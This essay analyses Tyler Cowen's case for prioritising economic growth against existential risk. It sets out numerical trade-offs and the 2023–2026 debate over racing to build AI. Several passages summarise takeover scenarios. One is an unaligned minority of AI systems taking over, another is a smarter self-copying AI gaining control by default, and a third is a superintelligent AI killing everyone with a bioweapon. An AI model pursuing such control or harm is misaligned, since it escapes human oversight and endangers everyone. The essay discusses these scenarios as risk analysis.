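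Although a cap on the risk of catastrophe is easy to state, it is hard to justify any particular number. The cap also has to apply to the total risk, because ten projects allowed 1 percent each would bring the chance of catastrophe to almost 10 percent. And a cap treats all risks below the limit alike, so a society could use most of the permitted risk on a technology that made people only slightly richer. The AI Futures Project's proposed legal maximum for AI companies is such a cap, although it limits the risk per month rather than the total over all time.

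A penalty lets people weigh the risk against the size of the gain. For the technology in the example, a society would refuse a 10 percent risk if it counted the loss of civilization at more than 1.8 times its ordinary value, and a 1 percent risk only if it counted the loss at more than 19.8 times that value. Turning down Dourado's gamble takes a weight above 2, so anyone who does so must also turn down the 10 percent risk, but could still accept the 1 percent risk. Cowen's refusal at 51 to 49 requires a weight of only 1.04, so it doesn't show whether he would accept either risk.

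A fixed penalty also doesn't solve the problem of repeated play. If a society that counts the loss double accepts the 1 percent risk once, it has the same reason to accept it the next time. If it accepts 100 such technologies, its chance of surviving them all is about 37 percent.

A curved utility function handles these gambles better. With γ = 1.5, a 20 percent rise in consumption adds about 4 percent to the utility of people who consume ten times the neutral level, at which life is no better than death. They would therefore accept a risk of at most 3.9 percent for that rise. People who consume 100 times the neutral level would not accept even a 1 percent risk for the same percentage rise. A society that followed this rule would become more careful as it grew and would eventually stop taking such gambles.

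The curvature of the utility function can justify refusing Dourado's gamble but not Cowen's. Dourado's gamble offers more wealth to the same people, whereas the bet Cowen put to Bankman-Fried offers a second population. The people on the second Earth would enjoy their lives as much as the people on the first, so the falling value of extra consumption doesn't make their existence worth less. To refuse Cowen's bet, someone has to believe that losing the only civilization is worse than failing to gain another. Economists can estimate γ from how people treat their own consumption, but that evidence doesn't show how much worse extinction is, so Dourado's question about how to choose the coefficient remains open.

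If avoiding extinction had strict priority over growth, a society would always choose the option with the lowest chance of extinction and would use growth only to break ties. It would give up ending poverty to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction. This is the most cautious of the rules, but it doesn't always favour slower growth. If people faced a 2 percent chance of extinction from some other cause, and the technology removed that danger but carried a 1 percent chance of extinction itself, they would have to adopt it. Under this rule, growth would be valuable mainly as a means of survival, which differs from the philosophy of *Stubborn Attachments*.

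### Which rule fits Cowen's view?

The word "weight" suggests a penalty that can be balanced against other considerations. Cowen's remarks to Wiblin on Conversations with Tyler mostly fit this. Asked why he focused on raising the growth rate and not on keeping it from falling to zero, he said that maximizing sustainable growth already covers both, because a society whose growth goes to zero is "knocked out of the box". But he also accepted that if civilized society might end quite soon, people can't use the long run to decide what is better and are left with bare moral rules, so growth maximization no longer applies. This looks more like a threshold than a penalty, and Cowen did not say how high the risk must be to cross it.

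He also doubted that people could make themselves safer by giving up technology. He imagined a 70 percent chance that the world would end, perhaps in nuclear war, unless people lived like Tolkien's hobbits. Even then he wouldn't recommend trying, because only brutal totalitarians could impose such a life, and the attempt might bring the war sooner. He preferred to make existing technology safer, for example with better warning systems. This is a good objection to abolishing modern society, but a weaker one to giving up a single dangerous project, since people could do that without giving up modern life.

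Wiblin raised the Soviet Union as a real case in which growth and danger came together. Its economy grew very quickly under Stalin, which helped it defeat the Nazis and later build nuclear weapons. Cowen thought the growth was a huge benefit on balance. Wiblin answered that this was clear only in hindsight, and that someone in 1949 could reasonably have feared that the standoff would destroy humanity. Cowen conceded that people don't understand nuclear stability very well. He added that the theorists who had expected another nuclear war soon after 1945 may have been right about the odds, in which case the world was lucky. If so, surviving the Cold War doesn't show that the risk was worth taking, just as a winning streak at double or nothing wouldn't show that it was wise to play.

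Cowen's stronger defence was that rich countries were nowhere near having to choose between faster growth and survival. Wiblin agreed that stagnation in the United States would be dangerous, but he doubted that raising growth from 4 to 8 percent would make a society more stable. Cowen replied that American growth was only 2.7 percent in 2018, despite a strong job market and a large fiscal stimulus, and that he saw little danger of growth fast enough to throw society off track. That answer is reasonable for ordinary reforms such as better schools or looser zoning, but it doesn't help much with a technology that is dangerous at any rate of growth.

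Cowen worked on the book for about 20 years, and earlier drafts contained much more about existential risk. He began cutting that material when the legal scholar Richard Posner published a book on the subject, and he thought that other writers, many of them effective altruists, had since covered it well. He told Wiblin that he had never repudiated the ideas and endorsed most of what effective altruists had written, but that growth was the more underrated topic. He gave a similar explanation in his Foresight Institute talk, where he also said that his argument suits modest timescales better than extremely long ones.

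The published book keeps Cowen's Principle of Growth, a default of choosing growth when in doubt, but it has no matching default for doubts about survival. Cowen has not said that the drafts contained one, and he didn't offer one when Dourado asked.

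## How growth advocates respond to the risk of AI catastrophe

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people, is the closest real case to the gamble Dourado described. Its builders hope it will make the world much richer, and some of them fear it could kill everyone. Cowen wants the United States to build it quickly. Rivalry with China has been one of his reasons since late 2022, but his other reasons have changed.

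### A world without a magic wand

In December 2022 Cowen gave an online talk on effective altruism for the University of St Andrews. The event notice from CEPPA (2022), a research centre there, listed the importance of existential risk relative to maximizing growth as one of his topics. Cowen said he was more sceptical than many effective altruists about putting existential risk first. He worried more about war than about AGI. He thought a major nuclear war would probably leave survivors but set them back many millennia, with no obvious path to recovery.

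Cowen also thought that effective altruists underrate how small yearly risks add up, and he saw quite a good chance of something like a major nuclear war within a thousand years. He expected technology to make such weapons cheaper and so available to more people. He doubted that the world as we know it would last that long, and said that hopes of settling the galaxy in 30,000 years looked to him like Pascal's wager. On that view, extinction destroys less future value than it would if humanity could expect to last millions of years. But a short future also leaves less time for the compounding on which his case for growth depends.

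The New Savanna blog post *Tyler Cowen on the existential risk of AI* (2023) reproduces Cowen's remarks about AI. He could see the case for halting AI everywhere if someone had a magic wand to do it, but he argued that nobody does, because the United Nations is powerless and several countries are developing AI at once. He saw the real choice as whether the United States or China would come first. He wanted the United States to win, partly on utilitarian grounds and partly because he thinks people cannot avoid taking sides, so he favoured going "full steam ahead".

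Cowen had little faith in alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. If AI becomes powerful enough to destroy everything, he reasoned, the least safe system matters most, and aligning 97 percent of systems would leave the other 3 percent free to take over. This undercuts his own case for racing, because an American lead offers little protection if one bad system anywhere is enough to cause catastrophe. The lead would help only if the leader could then stop everyone else from building such systems, which comes close to the global control that Cowen had just called impossible.

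### The end of stasis

Cowen gave a simpler reason in an interview with the magazine The Point, excerpted in The Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen*. He said he had never believed that AI would rise up and destroy the world, because a language model only predicts text and cannot act on its surroundings. That argument is much weaker now that companies sell AI agents that operate computers and carry out long tasks.

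Cowen made his fullest argument in a March 2023 Marginal Revolution post, *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*. He wrote that most living Americans have known only a period of American dominance without radical technological change. He argued that AI was about to bring such change, and that events in Ukraine and Taiwan might end American dominance.

Cowen compared AI with the printing press, which helped bring about the scientific and industrial revolutions but also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler. Nobody in Gutenberg's time foresaw any of this, yet people replaying history would choose to have the press. He concluded that nobody can foresee even the medium-term effects of AI, so the right response to predictions of doom is "radical agnosticism". He considered every specific scenario unlikely, including extinction. He also suspected that people argue themselves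 into pessimism because destruction is much easier to describe than the workings of a good future.

To the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land, Cowen replied that the old stability is ending anyway, so society cannot stay on the ground and should at least gain something from the change. He argued that AI could spread intelligence widely, help with other existential risks and prolong American leadership, while waiting might mean facing "a 'more Chinese' version of the alignment problem". He saw no prospect of an international agreement when governments could not even revive the World Trade Organization or stop the war in Ukraine. Despite the doubts he expressed at St Andrews, he supported practical work on alignment and had funded some of it through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures.

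In May 2023 Cowen discussed AI risk with the economist Russ Roberts on the podcast EconTalk. According to the episode summary that Cowen posted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, he argued that people worried about the risk need a more convincing case and are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain. His point about the state resembles his objection to making people live like hobbits. It is strongest against a worldwide ban that governments would have to enforce for decades, and much weaker against voluntary safety audits or more money for research.

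### A modest forecast

In his 2026 statements, Cowen is confident about AI and says less about catastrophe. In February he told Sullivan and Finer (2026), in *AI With a Western Soul*, that the smartest AI systems are very Western in outlook, which is arguably "the biggest soft power win in all of human history". In March he published *How to Lose the AI Arms Race*, whose subtitle on The Free Press' *Tyler Cowen* page warns that America's enemies will not slow down even if its government does.

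*Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported in May that Cowen saw adjusting to a new reality, rather than mass unemployment, as the main difficulty. Cowen gave a keynote in New York the same month. According to the video's description, in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), he believes "human bottlenecks" will limit AI's effect to raising growth from about 2 percent a year to about 2.5 percent. He also expected longer lives, more opportunity for the world's poor and a loss of status for some elite professionals, and he called AI "plan A" for stabilizing public debt.

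In August a friend asked him what could stop or significantly slow AI, and he answered "Not much" in a column for The Free Press. He accepted that AI might be a financial bubble and that a major company might go bankrupt, but he expected the technical foundations of AI to survive, just as Amazon, eBay and Google kept growing after the dot-com crash. He was not much troubled that Situational Awareness, an AI-focused hedge fund, had lost $35 billion in two weeks of July.

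The growth forecast matters for the reconciliation because an extra half point of growth puts AI back inside the "cone" of outcomes to which Cowen limited his argument. But the bottlenecks that slow AI's benefits may not slow its dangers. A hospital may need years to reorganize its work around AI, but someone using AI to design a pathogen does not depend on that reorganization.

### Should the worried bet against the market?

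Also in August, Cowen challenged people who fear AI catastrophe to bet on it by buying out-of-the-money puts, options that pay off only if share prices fall a long way. He was answering the journalist Tom Chivers, who expected AI to boost the economy enormously but saw a real chance that it would kill everyone. Chivers therefore thought that betting against the market would lose money if AI boosted the economy and be useless if it killed everyone.

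In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), Cowen replied that a worried person could spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on puts and keep the rest of their portfolio invested in rising markets. He thought that most of the bad scenarios include a period of great alarm when the puts would pay off before everyone dies. If the catastrophe never came, the puts would have been unnecessary insurance. He suggested that worried people don't buy puts because, deep down, they sense that AI won't be so bad.

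One critic objected that by the time anyone worries about a takeover, AI systems will already control the infrastructure. Cowen answered in Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026) that the critic was already worried, and that it was odd to expect that mounting evidence would persuade no one else. Rob Wiblin had repeated several other objections, including that worried people don't know which stocks to short. Cowen replied that if so, the risk is not very systemic. He also thought uncertainty about timing was no excuse, since people can keep renewing their protection without a ten-year contract.

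Matthew Yglesias, who writes the newsletter Slow Boring, explained why this argument persuades few people who worry about AI. They typically believe that AI will become transformative and might then cause extinction. The second belief drives their views on policy, but the first matters most in financial markets. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, Yglesias (2026) recalled that the investment advice he had heard from them was mostly bullish, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. An investor who disagreed with them would think AI was a bubble. Yglesias did find it a little embarrassing for people worried about AI that their view is so hard to tell apart from optimism.

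Cowen's challenge is fair to people who are nearly certain of doom and also expect clear warnings, but many people who want more caution hold neither belief. Suppose option prices imply a 1 percent chance each year of a crash deep enough for the puts to pay off. Suppose also that someone thinks that AI has a 5 percent chance of killing everyone over the next 20 years and that half of these catastrophes would start with such a crash. That adds about 0.125 percentage points to the yearly chance of a crash, so the puts are worth about 12 percent more to this person than they cost. Sellers usually charge extra for insurance against crashes, so that advantage may disappear. For someone who puts the chance of extinction at 50 percent, the same puts are worth more than twice their price.

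Cowen's challenge also conflicts with his earlier agnosticism. He had said nobody could predict how AI disasters would unfold, but his claim that most would give investors time to cash in is such a prediction. If investors would have that much warning, governments could use it too, which would make preparing to slow down more practical than he allows.

### Does ignorance favour either side?

Scott Alexander replied to the March 2023 essay with *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, published on Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to argue that because nobody knows how something will go, it will be fine. He asked readers to imagine that astronomers spot an alien starship 100 miles long heading for Earth. The aliens might be missionaries or scientists, or they might all be dead. Someone could list a hundred possibilities, only one of which is that the aliens kill everyone, but that would not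 make the danger 1 percent, because the possibilities need not be equally likely and the list could always be longer.

Alexander also considered whether Cowen could appeal to a base rate. None of a hundred or so major inventions has killed humanity, which suggests that the next one won't either. But a more intelligent species arose among humanity's ancestors about a dozen times, and in Alexander's telling it wiped out its predecessor each time. Choosing between these comparisons requires arguing about what AI is like, which is the kind of argument Cowen wanted to avoid.

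Alexander's own rule for total uncertainty is no better. He would assign 50 percent to any statement he knew nothing about, but "AI will kill everyone", "AI will make everyone rich" and "AI will change little" can't all be 50 percent likely. The answer again depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. His 33 percent estimate comes from thinking about AI, not from this rule.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Cowen about nearly every other technology and wanted more growth and less regulation. He thought AI was different because it could pursue goals on its own. If people build something smarter and faster than themselves that can copy itself, he argued, it will gain control of the future by default, and most of the goals it might then pursue leave no room for humans. This argument doesn't depend on a long chain of specific events, so not knowing the details of what will happen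 doesn't refute it. Similarly, someone who knew about fire in prehistoric times could not have predicted the steam engine, but could have predicted that humans would come to dominate other animals. Mowshowitz may still be wrong that loss of control is the default.

Cowen's agnosticism also threatens his argument for growth. In *Stubborn Attachments* he handled uncertainty by looking for benefits so large that they stand out from the "froth". AI might bring such a benefit, but only if it turns out to be very powerful, and that power would also make it dangerous. If nobody can forecast the medium-term effects of AI, Cowen has no basis for forecasting, as he did in the same essay, that the good effects will considerably outweigh the bad. His best defence is that most new technologies have been good on balance. But those technologies remained tools, and their history is weak evidence about the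 chance of losing everything, because a society that had lost everything would not have survived to record it.

### Is stopping the only alternative?

Cowen's critics mostly accept that no one could freeze AI where it was in 2023. Mowshowitz, for example, had no hope of preventing the next generation of models, but he disagreed with Cowen about what follows from that. If everyone must eventually board some plane, he wrote, the sensible thing is to work on airplane safety first.

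Aschenbrenner's *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, published in April 2023, is the reply closest to Cowen's own outlook. He agreed that AI would do far more good than harm and that the United States must beat China. But he thought AGI would be the most powerful weapon ever made, since it would be like having 100 million of the world's best researchers, whom someone could set to work on a bioweapon. During the Cold War, false alarms came close to setting off nuclear war. People would want reliable command and control over AGI, and nobody yet knew how to provide it for systems smarter than their operators.

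Aschenbrenner likened the debate to the early pandemic, when some people wanted permanent lockdown and others wanted to let the virus spread. Vaccines offered an alternative to both. For AI he proposed an alignment effort on the scale of the American vaccine programme, together with independent audits that companies would agree to pass before releasing dangerous models. He opposed the six-month pause that some people were then demanding, because he expected developers to stockpile computing power and improved algorithms and catch up quickly afterwards. He thought a later pause, after a serious warning, might be worthwhile.

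He put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI at about 5 percent over 20 years, which he called "still scary high". He also noted that Cowen had dismissed attempts to forecast AGI and conceded a year later how fast AI was moving, while several people who had predicted that progress were now worried about control. A good record of predicting the speed of progress is only modest evidence of good judgment about its dangers, but it counts against the claim that forecasting in this field is hopeless.

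According to Aschenbrenner, Cowen complained that Alexander and Mowshowitz had not addressed China. But Mowshowitz had considered a hypothetical in which humanity has a 50 percent chance of dying if America builds AGI quickly and a 75 percent chance if China builds it first. He did not endorse these numbers, but he accepted that under them racing might be the least bad option, provided that people acknowledged the danger.

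The conclusion changes easily if slowing down makes AI safer. If a slower American programme cut the risk from an American AGI to 30 percent but gave China a 40 percent chance of finishing first, the total risk would be 0.6 × 30 plus 0.4 × 75, or 48 percent, slightly better than racing. If China's chance were 45 percent, the total would pass 50 percent and racing would be safer. Cowen may well be right that racing is safer, but he has to show how close China is and how much a delay would reduce the risk, and he cannot do that while remaining agnostic about AI.

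### Pethokoukis and the prospects of a slowdown

James Pethokoukis, who wrote *The Conservative Futurist* and writes the newsletter *Faster, Please!*, is another growth advocate who wants AI development to continue. He divides people into "Up Wingers", who welcome technological progress, and "Down Wingers", who resist it. In the newsletter's *FP! Week In Review #41*, he complained that Down Wingers had held an "obscenely strong position" in society for half a century. In the full title of the newsletter's *AI acceleration*, he calls acceleration "the solution to AI risk".

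In Pethokoukis (2026), in *FP! Week In Review #43*, he gave five reasons to doubt that government would do much to slow AI:

- He had watched earlier attempts to regulate social media.
- AI could bring enormous benefits.
- American politics is polarized.
- The Trump administration could not manage a major governance effort.
- The United States is competing with China.

He also did not expect profit-seeking companies to slow down on their own. Four of these reasons are about whether a slowdown will happen, while only the benefits of AI, and perhaps competition with China, are about whether it should.

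Pethokoukis was also less sure than Cowen that nothing could slow AI. More than a thousand people in the industry had signed a letter asking Washington to help "deliberately pace the frontier", and he noticed that forecasts of AGI on the prediction sites Metaculus and Kalshi kept moving later despite rapid progress. He suggested that forecasters might already expect a deliberate slowdown. In September, *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quoted Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become common. Together, these points make Cowen's "not much" look less certain, though they don't prove that a slowdown will work.

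Pethokoukis is harsher about detailed stories of catastrophe. The AI Futures Project published a scenario called AI 2027, in which a race between America and China ends either with a superintelligent AI killing everyone with a bioweapon or with a small committee controlling it. In *Superintelligence soon*, Pethokoukis (2026) proposed that one plainly absurd premise is enough to dismiss a whole scenario, and he thought the project's later scenario, AI 2040, rested on one. He also found AI 2040's economic argument weak, even for readers who accept the technology. This is a reasonable way to treat a single story, since every step must happen for the story to come true. It doesn't show that the total chance of catastrophe is small, because catastrophe could happen in many other ways.

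The economics blogger Noah Smith, who is also optimistic about technology, has moved away from Cowen and Pethokoukis's position. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, published on his blog Noahpinion, he described how superintelligent AI might rescue humanity from low fertility and the end of human-driven science, but said he had become much more worried about AI killing people than he was three years earlier.

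### What half a point of growth could justify

Cowen's forecast can be used to estimate how much risk his own principles would allow. Over a century, growth at 2.5 percent multiplies income by 11.8, compared with 7.2 at 2 percent, a gain of 63 percent. The table shows the largest one-time chance of extinction that a society should accept for this gain if it compares expected incomes at the end of the period. The last two columns apply a penalty, which is one way to interpret Cowen's "special weight".

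| How long the extra half point lasts | Income, relative to 2 percent growth | No special weight | Extinction counts double | Extinction counts 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 1.10 times | 9.3% | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 100 years | 1.63 times | 38.7% | 24.0% | 3.1% |
| 1,000 years | 133 times | 99.2% | 98.5% | 86.8% |

The bottom row shows that combining long compounding with a fixed penalty gives absurd results. Over a thousand years, even a twentyfold penalty would let a society take an 87 percent chance of extinction for half a percentage point of growth. Cowen can avoid this by keeping to modest timescales, as he said he prefers, but then the gain is also modest. If AI raises growth for only 20 years, Aschenbrenner's 5 percent risk is too high for anyone who counts extinction at more than about twice its ordinary value.

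Extra consumption is worth less to richer people, which lowers the acceptable risk much further. Suppose γ = 1.5, the population is constant, people now consume ten times the neutral level, and the extra half point of growth lasts indefinitely. If only the next century counted, the acceptable risk would be 2.3 percent. If civilization would otherwise last a thousand years, the outer limit that Cowen suggested at St Andrews, it would be about 0.65 percent, and for 10,000 years about 0.06 percent. Pluralists may want to raise these numbers to account for the discoveries and art that Cowen values, which consumption leaves out, and for the longer lives he expects from AI.

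Few people propose giving up AI forever, so the cost of a delay is more relevant to policy than the cost of a permanent ban. If the rise in growth came ten years late, income would be about 5 percent lower from then on. On expected income alone, the delay would be worth it if it removed an extinction risk of more than about 4.8 percent. The threshold would fall to about 2.4 percent if extinction counted double, and to 0.25 percent if it counted twentyfold. Under Cowen's low growth forecast, then, a delay would sacrifice little income. Someone who expects AI to multiply growth several times over would expect to lose much more by waiting, but must also believe that AI will be powerful enough to be dangerous.

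### Who has to prove what

On EconTalk, Cowen put the burden of proof on people who worry about AI. This is a sensible default for ordinary inventions, since critics have wrongly opposed many useful ones and a society can usually correct its mistakes. But no society can correct extinction, and giving extinction special weight means acting on a smaller probability of it, so worried people would not have to show that disaster is likely. With the twentyfold penalty and a ten-year delay, advocates of full speed would need good grounds for thinking that the delay would reduce the risk by less than a quarter of a percentage point.

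Those who want to slow AI development have to show that doing so would reduce the risk. Slowing down could leave people in more danger if it lets a less careful rival take the lead, or gives a government powers that it keeps and abuses. Cowen is right to ask for that evidence, and the replies from 2023 offer little of it beyond Aschenbrenner's proposals for research and audits.

Cowen has not given his own probability of an AI catastrophe. In 2023 he called it a "distant possibility", and Alexander asked whether that meant 33 percent, 5 to 10 percent or 1 percent. If a delay could remove the whole risk, each of those figures is above the quarter-point threshold.

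## The case for putting safety before growth

Cowen and the people who put safety first share a moral starting point. On Conversations with Tyler, Wiblin asked Cowen whether he simply adds up the consequences for everyone, and Cowen said yes, subject to rights. Someone who agrees can still put growth second, because extinction would prevent all the future lives that Cowen wants to improve.

Parfit had made the basic point in *Reasons and Persons*, where he compared a war that kills 99 percent of humanity with one that kills everyone. As Thorstad recounts in *High risk, low reward*, Parfit thought the second war many times worse, although it kills only 1 percent more of humanity. Survivors of the first war could rebuild over some centuries, but the second would prevent the lives of everyone who would have come later.

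The philosopher Toby Ord built on this in his book on existential risk, *The Precipice* (2020), where he put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. Spread evenly over 80 years, that is a hazard rate of about 0.23 percent a year, more than twice the rate that Stern assumed. Participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median estimate of 19 percent for human extinction by 2100. These numbers are informed guesses, and there is no record of past extinctions of civilizations to check them against.

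### Astronomical waste

The best-known argument for putting safety first, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), begins with a reason to speed up technology. Bostrom starts from the roughly 10¹³ stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. If each star could support 10 billion people, some 10²³ people could live there at once. Every second of delay in settling those stars would then mean more than ten trillion fewer lives. If future people could live as computer simulations, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second. A utilitarian who wants to maximize welfare therefore seems to have no more urgent task than speeding up technology.

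Bostrom then compares settling the stars late with never settling them. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today can change the date of settlement by decades at most. If settlement would bring a billion good years, arriving ten years late loses one part in 100 million of the total. Adding one percentage point to the risk of extinction loses a hundredth of the expected total, as much as a delay of 10 million years. Bostrom concludes that, for this kind of utilitarian, maximizing expected welfare reduces to "Minimize existential risk!"

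The number of stars does not affect this conclusion, because both losses are shares of the same future. The argument depends only on a very long future, little or no discounting, and welfare that adds up across people. Cowen accepts the last two, so he can reject the argument only by denying that the future will be very long.

Bostrom's maxim doesn't say that slower growth is safer. If faster growth reduced the total risk, the maxim would favour faster growth.

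Bostrom also considers people who care only about those who are alive now or who will exist whatever anyone does. For them, extinction is bad mainly because it cuts existing lives short, by perhaps 40 years each. That is a disaster on the scale of world poverty, but it doesn't outweigh every other concern. They also have a reason to hurry, because advanced medicine might arrive in time to keep some of them alive for far longer. Bostrom thinks they have to balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe. Cowen cannot defend speed on these grounds, because he compares whole societies and accepts that the people in them will be different individuals.

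### What a year's delay costs

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord draws the future as a curve that plots the value of human life in each year against time. The total value of the future is the area under the curve, which equals the average value per year multiplied by the number of years.

Suppose that population is constant, civilization ends on a fixed date, and future welfare is not discounted. If welfare soon reaches a ceiling, a year's delay loses at most one year of welfare at the ceiling, or 1/T of a future that lasts T years. If welfare instead keeps rising in proportion to income at 2 percent a year, a year's delay lowers welfare in every later year by about 2 percent, so the total loss is about 2 percent of future welfare however long the future lasts. The last two columns of the table give the longest delay worth accepting to remove a one-time extinction risk of 1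 percent.

| Civilization lasts | Cost of a year's delay, with a ceiling | Longest delay, with a ceiling | Longest delay, with welfare rising 2 percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 years | 0.13% | 7.5 years | 6 months |
| 1,000 years | 0.1% | 10 years | 6 months |
| 10,000 years | 0.01% | 100 years | 6 months |
| 1 million years | 0.0001% | 10,000 years | 6 months |
| 1 billion years | 0.0000001% | 10 million years | 6 months |

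The dispute therefore depends on how long civilization will last and whether welfare keeps rising. The last column is hard to believe. After a thousand years of 2 percent growth, income would be about 400 million times today's, and the column assumes each person would be 400 million times better off. Cowen's guess that life might become about twice as good implies a ceiling on welfare, as does any curvature γ above 1. Even if γ equals 1 and welfare rises forever, a year's delay never loses more than 2/T of the future. The loss is independent of the horizon only if γ is below 1.

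Progress could continue through more people instead of better lives. Cowen said on Conversations with Tyler that once technology can make people about as happy as they can be, progress will become "a numbers game", and he saw no obvious limit to it. But he also expects humanity to stay on Earth, and if the population grew at 2 percent a year for a thousand years, there would be more than 6,000 people per square metre, oceans included.

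Settling space would raise the limit without changing the result much. Wiblin pointed out in the same conversation that a civilization spreading in all directions grows like a sphere, so its size rises with the cube of time. A year's delay would then lose about 4/T of the future, which is still tiny when T is large. Wiblin added that the expansion of the universe puts about a billionth of the reachable stars out of range each year, which is also too small to justify much risk.

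### Does progress bring the end closer?

In all these calculations, the date on which civilization ends is fixed. Ord examines that assumption in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), published by the research organization Forethought. He imagines a burst of progress that puts everything, including science, wealth and morals, one year ahead of where it would have been.

If an outside event such as the death of the sun ends civilization, a burst of growth that puts civilization a year ahead is good. People skip one year at today's quality of life and get an extra year at the final quality, which is probably much higher. But if civilization ends because of something it develops, such as a weapon that destroys it soon after being invented, the burst also brings the invention forward by a year. People then live through the same sequence of years without the first one, so the total value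 is lower. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving, where the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

Speeding up progress by a year always means one less year at the present level, and it adds a year at the final level only if the end date is fixed. It is therefore worthwhile only if the probability of a fixed end date, multiplied by the final level, exceeds the present level. If life will eventually be ten times as good as now, that probability has to be above 10 percent. If life will be only twice as good, as Cowen guesses, it has to be above 50 percent.

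Cowen's own forecast makes that test hard to pass. He expects civilization to end in war, and Ord lists nuclear war among the endings that progress can bring closer. Part of Cowen's reasoning fits an end whose timing doesn't depend on progress, since he argues that even a small yearly chance of war means war will eventually happen. But he also expects technology to make terrible weapons cheap, and faster progress would make them cheap sooner.

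Ord thinks economists missed the problem because their models usually let progress continue forever. In such a model there is always another, better year to bring forward, which he finds "troublingly reminiscent of a Ponzi scheme" because the debt never comes due. Cowen's Crusonia plant has the same problem. The plant never dies, so the comparison leaves out whether feeding it would shorten its life.

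Ord, who calls himself an advocate for progress, does not conclude that progress is bad. He leaves open which kind of ending is more likely, and notes that progress may still be much better than stagnation. Progress might also lengthen the future by protecting people from asteroids and volcanoes, but he thinks natural risks are too small for this to help much. Speeding up only some kinds of progress, such as better institutions, might be good even if speeding up everything is bad, but he warns that speeding up the remaining kinds would then be even worse. In *Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies*, a Progress Forum thread, the only reply to a request for a good answer points to Aschenbrenner's argument that growth can itself reduce the danger.

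### Cowen's shorter future

Cowen has conceded that existential risk far outweighs growth on extremely long timescales, according to the summary of his Foresight Institute talk. He had made the same argument in a talk at Stanford. When Dwarkesh Patel asked about the Stanford talk on his podcast in July 2020, Cowen could barely remember it, but he recalled arguing that the time horizon must be neither too long nor too short. If it is too long, he said, "You just care about safety."

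Cowen's figure was another 700 or 800 years, which he called semi-joking but also semi-serious. He later told the podcaster Lex Fridman that this was the best case and a generous one. When Patel raised Steven Pinker's evidence that violence has declined, Cowen answered that the data fit equally well with wars becoming rarer but worse. He also thought destruction is much easier than building, so the innovations of free societies might not protect them from one reckless general or a false alarm.

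He was more hopeful in 2018, when he told Wiblin that civilization had at least a 10 percent chance of falling back to a much poorer and more violent state within a thousand years. If the chance were exactly 10 percent and the hazard rate constant, civilization would last about 9,500 years on average, some 13 times as long as his later figure. He also said that even if everything ended in 10,000 years, the benefits of higher growth would dominate a moral calculation. That may well be true of most of today's political disputes, but it would not be true of a choice between faster growth and a lower risk of extinction, because in the table a 1 percent extinction risk over that horizon is as bad as a century of delay.

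Even if only 750 years remain, removing a 1 percent risk is worth up to seven and a half years of delay. If quality of life only doubles, and does so early, removing the risk is worth about 15 years of delay, because people then lose only the difference between the old life and the new one for each year they wait. The short horizon removes the astronomical numbers from the argument, but it doesn't justify putting growth before safety.

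### Is the horizon a discount rate by another name?

In an expected-value calculation, a constant hazard rate works exactly like a discount rate. An average future of 750 years corresponds to a rate of about 0.13 percent a year, which is slightly higher than Stern's but much lower than the rates Cowen attacks. At that rate, a life 500 years from now keeps about half its weight.

Cowen's horizon reflects doubt about whether future people will exist, and he would count them fully if they did. He can therefore fairly deny that he is discounting their welfare out of impatience. New evidence about war or weapons could change his figure for the horizon, but it would not bear on whether a person's birth date matters morally.

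Cowen's horizon becomes a problem when he treats it as fixed. Ord notes that uncertainty about survival has an effect similar to discounting, but he objects to treating the risk as fixed, because people's choices can change it. Cowen expects a short future because he expects war, and preventing war would lengthen it. If people could permanently halve his hazard rate, the average future would grow from 750 to 1,500 years. That would be worth as much as doubling the quality of every life in the original 750 years, which is about the gain he expects from technology.

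Cowen also treats an uncertain horizon as if he knew it. The blog Applied Divinity Studies made this objection in a 34-page review of his book. Cowen praised and quoted the review in Marginal Revolution's *The Moral Foundations of Progress* (2021). Suppose someone is 99 percent confident that humanity will die out within 1,000 years and gives a 1 percent chance to a future of a million years. The expected length of the future is then about 11,000 years, and the unlikely long future accounts for 91 percent of it. A 1 percent extinction risk therefore reduces expected welfare by about 110 years' worth, compared with ten if the thousand years were certain.

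Cowen rejects such reasoning as another Pascal's wager, and he told Patel that he wanted something "that works for humans on earth". His objection is strong against Bostrom's claim that even the slightest effect on the chance of settling the stars outweighs any effect on its timing. Nobody can estimate effects that small, and a rule based on them could require almost anything. The objection is weaker against a 1 percent chance of lasting a million years, because people routinely insure against events that are about that likely.

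Humanity could have a long future without space travel. Ord puts the typical lifespan of a species at about a million years, and humans have existed for roughly 300,000. The Earth should stay habitable for about another billion years. Cowen's horizon of a few centuries is therefore supported only by his expectation of war, not by his doubts about space travel.

### What can people do about it?

Cowen has another reply that doesn't depend on the horizon. When Wiblin said on Conversations with Tyler that he usually advised people to work on preventing nuclear war before trying to raise growth, Cowen agreed that nuclear weapons were always the number one issue. But he said he didn't know what an ordinary person could do about them, whereas most people could do something for growth. He said he would be keen to fund good ideas for lowering the risk.

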